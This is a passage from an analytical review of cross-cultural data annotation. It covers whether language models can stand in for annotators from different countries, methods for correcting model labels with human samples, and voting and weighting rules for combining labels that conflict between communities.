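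Brown and colleagues didn't test the effect of country and reduced race to white and non-white, so their conclusion that under-representing particular groups isn't a substantial concern when models label data is too broad. If two groups label almost alike, as many American demographic groups seem to, a model can't agree with one much more than with the other. Singaporean and American panels differ more, and GPT-4 matched one better than the other.

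### Emotions about art

ArtECulture is the best test of recent models across cultures. Chen and colleagues asked 16 models which of nine emotions a picture would evoke in English, Chinese or Arabic speakers. They scored the answers against each language group's majority label. Every model did best on the English labels, and 15 did worst on the Arabic ones.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall |
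|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (best overall) | 59% | 51% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 51% | 33% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 42% | 32% | 44% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 39% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with cultural notes | 59% | 64% | 44% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B after fine-tuning | 67% | 77% | 62% | 69% |
| One human annotator, on average | 71% | 76% | 70% | 72% |

The last row is the average share of annotators who chose the majority emotion. It slightly overstates human performance, because each person's vote helped decide the majority, but the unaided models still scored far lower. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 40% on Arabic labels, only a little above the 36% of pictures on which two language groups matched on average.

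Chen and colleagues wrote the prompts in the language of the community they were asking about, which may have made some models look worse. Qwen matched 39% of Chinese labels with a Chinese prompt, but 50% with an English one. For Arabic labels, the match was 38% with either an Arabic or an English prompt, and 30% with a Chinese one.

The cultural notes came from the training part of the dataset. For each object or scene, they listed the emotion a community most often associated with it and some possible reasons. The notes raised Qwen's match with Chinese labels by 25 points, but randomly chosen notes raised it by 16, so nearly two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on having the right notes for the picture. Chen and colleagues explain that any notes push a model towards emotions common in the dataset. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning which labels Chinese annotators tend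 to use, rather than how they react to particular objects or scenes.

Fine-tuning brought Qwen close to a single human annotator on the English and Chinese labels, and also helped on pictures from the separate dataset by Dai and colleagues. But it made the model's explanations worse. Native speakers preferred the explanations from before fine-tuning in 59% of comparisons for English, 76% for Chinese and 68% for Arabic.

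This is good evidence that a model can extend a community's labels to new pictures. But the fine-tuning used about 74,000 human annotations, nearly a third of them from Arabic speakers. It wouldn't have worked for a community whose labels nobody had collected.

### PLURAL and training on survey answers

Surveys reach many countries where annotation platforms have few workers. Agarwal and colleagues used this advantage to build PLURAL, a dataset of about 500,000 synthetic preferences based on survey answers from 2,000 people, 100 in each of 20 countries. They made it as follows:

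1. They kept survey questions about what people ought to do, such as how to balance family and leisure, and dropped questions about facts or personal habits.
2. They gave a language model one person's answers to a group of related questions, along with that person's demographic profile.
3. The model wrote a realistic request for advice, a reply that fitted the person's answers and a contrasting reply.
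4. A second prompt expanded both replies to sound more like a chatbot's.

For example, if a respondent told an interviewer that family mattered more than leisure, that answer might become a request for advice about a family visit that clashes with a holiday. The respondent never saw the request or either reply.

Agarwal and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the fine-tuned models on 900 dilemmas, and another model scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. The researchers compared these scores with country profiles from GLOBE, an older study of middle managers. Fine-tuning reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India) compared with the original model. Naming the user's country in the prompt reduced it by only 1.4–6.3%, which wasn't significant. Even putting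 the country's actual GLOBE scores in the prompt didn't help consistently.

Basing the data on real survey answers seems to help. In a separate comparison for India, data based on real answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while the same amount of data written from invented personas reduced it by 7.0%.

However, the five fine-tuned models differed much less than the five countries did, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a change that all five models shared, such as more respect for hierarchy, rather than from anything specific to India or Japan. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile, and the Japanese model against India's, would help to distinguish these explanations. A simpler training method kept 30% of the variation, so part of the loss comes from the method rather than the data.

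### What does "typical of my country" measure?

Agarwal and colleagues also showed pairs of replies to 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan and asked which was more typical of values in their country. Evaluators chose the PLURAL model's reply over the original Llama model's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be chance. Some evaluators described the PLURAL model's replies as "quintessentially Indian" or mentioned traditional Japanese virtues.

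These judgments help catch replies that sound foreign. They don't show that people in the country would prefer the reply the evaluators picked, or that the model would label a post as those people do. Evaluators can also recognise a stereotype as typical. Because they chose between only two replies, the one they picked might still have matched the country's values poorly. The researchers also selected the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

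Asking annotators what is typical also hides disagreement within a country. Suppose 70% of people think adult children should live near their parents and 30% don't. Everyone could correctly identify the first view as more typical. A model that always expressed that view would then win every comparison, even though it would be wrong about 30% of the population.

### Correcting model labels with a human sample

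Instead of trying to make a model imitate a community, researchers can measure its errors and subtract them. The basic method is called prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = model's average on all items + average of (human rating − model rating) on the sample

Suppose a model rates 1,000 posts for offensiveness and its ratings average 1.6. Fifty Egyptians, chosen at random, each rate one randomly chosen post, and their ratings are on average 0.4 below the model's for the same posts. The corrected estimate of the average Egyptian rating is then 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. This correction removes the model's consistent errors, even large ones, but errors that vary unpredictably widen the margin of error.

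If the gap between human and model ratings has a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% margin is 0.22 (1.96 × 0.8 / √50). Human ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 1.3, would give a margin of 0.36, and the researchers would need about 130 people instead of 50 to reduce it to 0.22. A model is unlikely to reduce the number of people needed much further for this kind of rating. In the 21-country study by Davani and colleagues, annotators' personal baselines alone had a standard deviation of about 0.8, and no model of a country can predict those.

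Mehrotra and colleagues extended the method to estimate a separate average for each group. Their version, Perspective-Driven Inference, starts with a random sample of human ratings and uses it to find the groups whose ratings the model predicts worst. It then collects more ratings from those groups and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

They tested it on 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, using GPT-5.2 and 200 of the human ratings at a time. The table shows how far the estimated averages were from those based on all the human ratings.

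| Method | Error, average of three age groups | Error, people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 20.1 points | 27.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 with a demographic persona | 19.7 points | 28.4 points |
| Corrected with a uniform random sample | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Corrected with extra ratings from poorly predicted groups | 6.0 points | 5.2 points |

The correction made a very large difference, but the extra sampling made hardly any. The extra sampling helped the oldest group by less than half a point and made the average across groups worse. On politeness, it helped the oldest group more (11.2 points against 13.6), but the average was again slightly worse. The main comparison omits the obvious baseline of using the 200 human ratings without a model, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5.2 reduced the number of annotators needed.

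The method should work for countries too, although Mehrotra and colleagues concentrated on age groups. It still needs people from every country. It also corrects a group's average rather than the label on each post, so it can estimate how offensive Egyptians find a collection of posts but can't produce reliable Egyptian labels for training a model.

### A test for replacing an annotator

A developer who needs labels for individual items can check whether a model is at least a fair substitute for one more person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

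1. The researchers set one annotator aside. For each item, they check how well that person's label matches the others' labels, and how well the model's label does.
2. They calculate how often the model matched at least as well as the person, and how often the person matched at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. The model beats that annotator if its figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts.
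4. They repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Because of the allowance, a model can pass even if it does slightly worse than the people it would replace. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but results varied within a task. For example, when models judged emotional support for LGBTQ+ teenagers, they all passed on sensitivity but all failed on four of the other nine qualities. Newer models would probably pass more often.

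None of the ten datasets compared countries. To use the test across countries, a developer would have to run it separately within each community, because a model tested against four American annotators and one Singaporean could pass by matching the Americans' labels.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model gets the highest possible score by always giving the majority label, or the average on a rating scale. An annotator who agrees with the majority can only tie with the model, and one who disagrees will match fewer of the other annotators than the model does. The test can therefore justify using a model in place of one more annotator when the developer wants only the majority label. It can't justify replacing a whole panel, because five copies of the ideal model would all give the same answer even if the community split 60 to 40 on a post.

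Calderon and colleagues suggest adapting the test for subjective tasks, for example by giving more weight to annotators from minorities. That could protect a known minority, but the developer would still have to decide whose disagreement matters and recruit those people.

### Cheap coverage and its costs

The case for using models is strongest where a community would otherwise have no coverage, as in countries where crowd platforms have hardly any workers. Models can also spare people from reading thousands of hateful posts. But Mehrotra and colleagues point out that correcting for a model's errors may place more of the labelling on groups that are already marginalised.

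Critics object that simulated annotators understate the variety within groups and repeat stereotypes. Brown and colleagues cite research in which models with political personas gave much less varied opinions than real people, and the similarity of PLURAL's five country models suggests the same problem. A simulated panel may therefore make a community's views look more uniform than they are.

A model may also imitate a country selectively. PLURAL's data includes arguments that men should have more right to a job than women, because some respondents held that view. Yet fine-tuning barely changed how closely the models matched countries on gender equality on average, perhaps because of their earlier safety training. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether matching a country on this point would be faithful representation or would reproduce harmful bias. A developer may welcome the models' resistance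 to change in a chatbot that gives advice, but it is a source of error in a simulated annotator that is supposed to show which posts Zimbabweans consider sexist.

Better models may reduce these errors, but the objection that nobody consulted the community would remain, just as a perfect election forecast wouldn't remove the reason to hold the election. This objection matters most when platforms use labels to decide what people may post, and much less when a researcher wants a rough first estimate. People can also object to the question, explain a new slur or change their minds, and a model trained on old data may miss all of this.

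A developer can reasonably use a model to choose which posts to show to a small human panel, or to extend that panel's labels after checking a random sample. A developer with no annotators from Zimbabwe could still generate "Zimbabwean" labels, but would have no way to tell how many were wrong.

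## How should labels that differ between communities be combined?

A developer who has reliable labels from every community still has to decide what to do when the labels conflict. Suppose a platform operates in Countries A, B and C and has surveyed enough people to know what share of its users in each would call a certain post hateful. The post mocks an ethnic group whose members live mainly in Country C.

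| Country | Share of the platform's users | Share who call the post hateful |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 65% |
| C | 10% | 90% |

Four reasonable rules lead to different results.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count every user equally | 0.7 × 30% + 0.2 × 65% + 0.1 × 90% = 43% | Not hateful |
| Count every country equally | (30% + 65% + 90%) / 3 = 62% | Hateful |
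| Let each country decide for itself | 30%, 65% and 90% | Not hateful in A, hateful in B and C |
| Defer to the targeted group | 90%, using Country C as a stand-in | Hateful |

More annotators wouldn't resolve this, because the shares are already accurate. Post-stratification can make a pool match the target population, but the developer still has to choose that population.

A developer who never considers how to weight the countries still weights them through the makeup of the annotator pool. If the pool happens to contain 100 annotators from each country, a simple majority vote counts the countries equally, which gives each user in C seven times the influence of a user in A. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting typically imposes a Western, white, male perspective, but whether it does depends on who is in the pool.

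### What each kind of label preserves

Developers can train a model on more than the majority label. The table shows what each alternative keeps, assuming the platform counts every user equally.

| What the model learns | Result for the example post | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| One majority label | Not hateful | The 43% who disagree |
| One label per country | Not hateful in A, hateful in B and C | Disagreement within each country, such as the 35% in B who don't find the post hateful |
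| The distribution of labels | 43% hateful, 57% not hateful | Who chose which label |
| Each annotator's labels | A prediction for every annotator | Little, but each person must label many items |
| The verdict of a chosen jury | Depends on who gets a seat | The views of people without a seat |

A distribution of labels, also called a soft label, shows that a post is contested but not who disagrees. The distribution would be the same if 43% of people in every country called the post hateful, in which case separate national rules would achieve nothing. The platform also has to turn 43% into a decision, for example by sending every post that 30% to 70% of people call hateful to a human reviewer.

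Modeling each annotator separately keeps information that a single combined label loses. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) proposed a model with a separate output for each annotator. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses predictions for individuals to let developers choose whose judgments count, by deciding how many seats each group gets on a jury. The system repeatedly draws annotators to fill the seats, averages each jury's predicted labels and reports the median of those averages.

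If a ten-person jury for the example post has seven jurors from A, two from B and one from C, an average of 4.3 jurors would call the post hateful, so the verdict is "not hateful". With three from A, three from B and four from C, the average is 6.45 jurors and the verdict becomes "hateful". A single jury would be unreliable, since about 20% of juries with the first composition would have a "hateful" majority by chance. Drawing many juries reduces this problem.

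Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for classifying toxic comments. The moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, and their juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, but this result doesn't show that the new classifications were better. The jurors also never see the new comments. A model predicts how they would label them, so the jury's verdict depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

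### How well do these methods work?

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared three ways of training the same language model. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. One version modelled individual annotators, with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and averaged the predictions from those outputs.

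| Training labels | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Distributions | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| Individual annotators' labels | 82.6% | 54.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't fix the problem and that developers should change how they collect labels, for instance by using a graded scale of harm. Their test is too strict to establish this. It scores predictions against the majority label, so a prediction counts as wrong whenever it matches the outvoted annotator's label. When three annotators split two to one, even a randomly chosen annotator's label would match the majority only two-thirds of the time.

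Averaging the individual predictions also discards much of what the model learned about individuals, as the researchers acknowledge. They couldn't test a jury with seats for different groups, because HateXplain doesn't record the annotators' backgrounds.

Bazaid and Zubiaga used a more suitable measure for their dataset of Arabic comments about women. They checked how closely each model's predictions matched the annotators' labels, separately for contested and unanimous comments. Training on label distributions improved the match on contested comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. A developer who wants a model to reflect disagreement better may therefore have to accept less certain predictions on comments where annotators agree.

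The models could not reliably identify contested comments with either distributions or individual labels. That is a problem for platforms that want to send such comments to human reviewers, as Muhumuza and colleagues recommend.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest recent comparison, a 2025 competition on learning from disagreement. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator would give, or both.

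The most relevant dataset is MultiPICo, the irony collection by Casola and colleagues, which has 506 annotators. The winning system, Opt-ICL, improved only slightly on simple baselines. It got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Its estimate of the share of annotators who would call a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 points for giving every reply the same distribution.

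Systems did much better on the paraphrase dataset, where the same four people rated all 500 items. The best system's predictions were off by 8% of the rating scale on average, compared with 36% for the simple baseline. Each person provided many more examples to learn from, and the best systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which few datasets include.

The three leading systems all predicted individual labels first and then combined them into a distribution. The second-placed system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a language model ten examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The Opt-ICL team found that such examples helped a great deal and that demographic details hardly helped. Another team, however, found that nationality and ethnicity improved a smaller model. A person's past labels seem more useful than their demographic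 group, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments.

Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system can predict the labels of new annotators. To form a jury from Country C, a platform would still need annotators from C who had already labeled items.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tests grouping annotators who tend to agree, as a compromise between modelling individuals and modelling countries. These groups don't have to follow national borders, which could be an advantage because people within a country disagree so much. But this also makes the groups harder to match to a population.

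### Does a label settle what should happen to a post?

When 90% of people in Country C call a post hateful, they don't necessarily think the platform should remove it. A person can find a post hateful and still think that others should be free to write it. A platform that wants to know what people think it should do has to ask them separately.

Even if they all wanted the post removed, that wouldn't settle whether it should be. Suppose 90% of people in C are offended by a photograph of two men holding hands. This lets us predict how people in C will react, but it isn't much of a reason to remove the photograph, which harms nobody. Relativists who say that the photograph really is offensive by C's standards would still need an argument for letting those standards determine what a gay couple may post.

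Labels are therefore evidence for a decision that also depends on how serious the harm is, who suffers it and what the author would lose if the content were removed.

### The case for local standards

Letting each country decide gives more people the outcome they think is right. If the example post stays up in A and comes down in B and C, the decision agrees with 71% of users (49% in A, 13% in B and 9% in C). Leaving it up everywhere agrees with 57%, and removing it everywhere agrees with 43%. People are also more likely to understand jokes and slurs from their own country.

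In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that countries could have separate AI systems based on their own citizens' feedback. They compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner, but warn that it could divide people unnecessarily and create systems with conflicting goals.

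The comparison doesn't hold for minorities, who can't easily leave a country whose majority dislikes them. Members of the targeted group who live in A would get no protection from the post, and A's majority might tolerate it out of prejudice against them. A national rule would still override 29% of users in the example. Zhang and colleagues found large differences in preferences within all five countries they surveyed, so national rules would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

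Some companies allow local variation only within common limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, didn't let local versions of ChatGPT override its more important rules, except to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says localisation may change an answer's language or tone but not the substance or balance of its facts. If a local law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

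### The case for common limits

Human rights law is the most prominent candidate for a common standard. In a 2018 report, David Kaye, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed that social media companies base their content rules on human rights law rather than "the varying laws of States or their own private interests", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report of the Special Rapporteur*. He also criticised companies for appealing to the needs of a vague "community". EFF, a digital rights group, agrees that companies often use this word for billions of people with little in common.

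A common standard would protect minorities whom a local majority is willing to abandon. *But Facebook's Not a Country* argues that it would also help companies resist improper government demands and give users a basis for holding companies to account. If the example post incited violence against the ethnic group, a platform using this standard could remove it everywhere, including in A.

Human rights law is too general to decide many of the cases that divide annotators. For example, reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether a platform should remove a post that makes a cruel joke but doesn't call for violence. Tech Policy Press' *The Limits of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* argues that the law still provides a framework for reaching answers and that its meaning develops through interpretation. Interpretation has, for example, given LGBT people more protection under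 the law.

But someone has to do the interpreting. Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, objects that the human rights approach gives power to experts "under the illusion of empowering the people". In the example, a panel of lawyers could decide what counts as hateful in C without asking anyone who lives there.

Companies can also abandon a voluntary commitment. Universidad de Palermo (2025) describes a consultation by Kaye's successor on "recent backsliding on human rights commitments" by major companies and states. Human rights law therefore works better as a limit on labelling rules than as a complete set of them, and only while companies respect it.

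### The case for extra weight to those harmed

A person in A who isn't bothered by the example post loses little if the platform removes it, but a member of the targeted group may face abuse if it stays up, so it seems unfair to count their judgments equally.

The necessary weight can be quite modest. If each user in C counts w times as much as a user elsewhere, the share of weighted votes for "hateful" is:

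(0.21 + 0.13 + 0.09w) / (0.9 + 0.1w)

This exceeds 50% once w is greater than 2.75. Even at that weight, C would have only about 23% of the total vote, so it would still need votes from A and B.

But somebody has to decide who counts as harmed, and they can't do that from labels alone. Followers of a powerful religion may sincerely say that criticism of their faith harms them. If their judgments get extra weight, a rule meant to protect the vulnerable could help a dominant group silence its critics. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring evidence of harm beyond offence, such as threats or discrimination. Members of a targeted group may also disagree with each other, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs. And many residents of Country C don't belong to the targeted group.

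### The case for fair voting rules

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. Its main attraction is that developers can compare rules for doing this by their general properties before knowing whom a particular decision will favour. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose treating annotators as voters and labels as candidates.

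The choice of voting rule matters most with three or more options. Suppose the platform can leave the example post up, add a warning or remove it. The 57% of users who don't find it hateful prefer leaving it up, then a warning, then removal. Another 23% prefer a warning, then removal, then leaving it up, and the remaining 20% prefer removal, then a warning, then leaving it up. The table shows how many users prefer each row's option to each column's.

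| | Leave up | Add warning | Remove | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | – | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Add warning | 43% | – | 80% | 61.5% |
| Remove | 43% | 20% | – | 31.5% |

The Copeland rule chooses the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, so the post stays up. The Borda rule chooses the option with the highest average ranking, which is the warning. Borda tends to favour compromises that few people rank last, even when a majority prefers something else.

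The warning wins under Borda only because removal is available. If the platform dropped that option, leaving the post up would beat the warning by 57% to 43%. It seems odd for an unpopular option to change the result, but ruling this out has a high price. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that for three or more options, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator:

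- It works whatever rankings the voters submit.
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.

Developers of chatbots already use such rules, often without saying so. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the standard way of learning from annotators' comparisons ranks replies by their Borda scores. This is exactly true only if comparisons are unlimited and the model can give each reply any score. Many developers first replace the votes on each pair of replies with the majority's choice, which turns the procedure into the Copeland rule. This step can determine whether a chatbot gives the compromise answer or the majority's favourite.

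Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose that leaving the example post up causes each of the 43% three units of distress, while removing it causes each of the 57% one unit of annoyance. For every 100 users, leaving it up causes 129 units of harm and removing it causes 57, so removal does less harm even though most people oppose it. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between strong opposing views, though two comparisons per person can under certain conditions.

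Asking for ratings instead of comparisons gives people a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of two evaluators who rate a reply 6 out of 10 and a third who thinks it deserves a 3. The third evaluator can lower the average from 5 to 4 by giving it a 0 instead. Using the median removes this incentive, since the median is 6 either way, but it also ignores how strongly the third evaluator objects.

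Fairness may also require looking at many decisions together. If users in A, who have 70% of the vote, agree with one another on ten disputed posts, they win every time. Bachmann and colleagues discuss proportionality, the idea that a group with 10% of the stakeholders should influence at least 10% of the decisions. C would then decide about one post in ten, perhaps the one its users care about most. But two people who wrote similar posts could be treated differently because a different country's view decided each case.

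A more basic objection is that a voting rule needs a list of voters and their weights, which is what the communities disagree about. Voting rules are commonly required to satisfy anonymity, meaning that swapping two voters' ballots must not change the result. This requirement supports the 43% figure and rules out extra weight for C if the voters are users, but it supports equal weight for C if the voters are countries with one ballot each. Bachmann and colleagues suggest settling such questions democratically, for instance through a council advised by experts, but someone would first have to decide who sits on the council. Voting rules also give a prejudiced judgment as much weight as a thoughtful one.

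A developer therefore can't use social choice theory to choose between A and C, but can use it to see what each rule would do. The four approaches can also be partly combined. A platform could remove incitement everywhere, let national majorities decide about milder posts, and ask a panel from the targeted group to review the posts that A's majority wants to keep. The platform would still need moral arguments for the limits and the panel's powers, because no set of labels can justify them.

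### What a dataset should document

Other people may disagree with a developer's rule for combining labels, so a dataset should let them apply a different one. They can't do this if the dataset gives only a single "not hateful" label for the example post. Publishing the 43% figure would let them choose a different cut-off, but not different weights. The table lists the information that other rules require.

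| What someone may want to do | What the dataset needs to record |
|---|---|
| Reweight the annotators to match a population | Individual labels, each annotator's relevant characteristics and how the developer recruited them |
| Use a separate rule for each community | Individual labels with the annotator's country, dialect or first language |
| Give targeted groups more weight | Whom each item targets, and which annotators say they belong to that group |
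| Model individuals or choose a jury | An anonymous ID that links all of a person's labels |
| Take account of strong feelings | Graded ratings or several comparisons per person, and possibly response times |

The dataset should also include the guidelines, the exact question in every language and a description of how the developer selected items. Users need to know whose labels the developer discarded and how it handled ties and "I don't know" answers. If the developer publishes a combined label, it should state the rule and weights used to produce it.

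Existing datasets meet some of these requirements. The four datasets in the 2025 competition share a format that includes individual labels, anonymous IDs, majority labels and distributions. They store annotators' backgrounds in a separate file. But the sarcasm dataset records only age and gender, so nobody can regroup its labels by country. D3CODE, from Davani and colleagues, does allow this. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, 44% of the annotations come with a written explanation, which can help show whether two people understood a question differently.

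"Country" also needs a definition. In a pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga selected annotators by residence alone, and some gave labels very different from the others'. They then adopted their strict criteria. These criteria suit studies of people raised in a country, but they exclude immigrants, whom a platform may want to count.

Developers may have to restrict access to some of this information to protect annotators' privacy. They can usually still publish each country's totals for an item, which are enough to update a label when the population changes. If the platform's users were later split 50%, 25% and 25% between A, B and C, the share calling the example post hateful would rise from 43% to 54%, and the majority label would change without any annotator changing their judgment.
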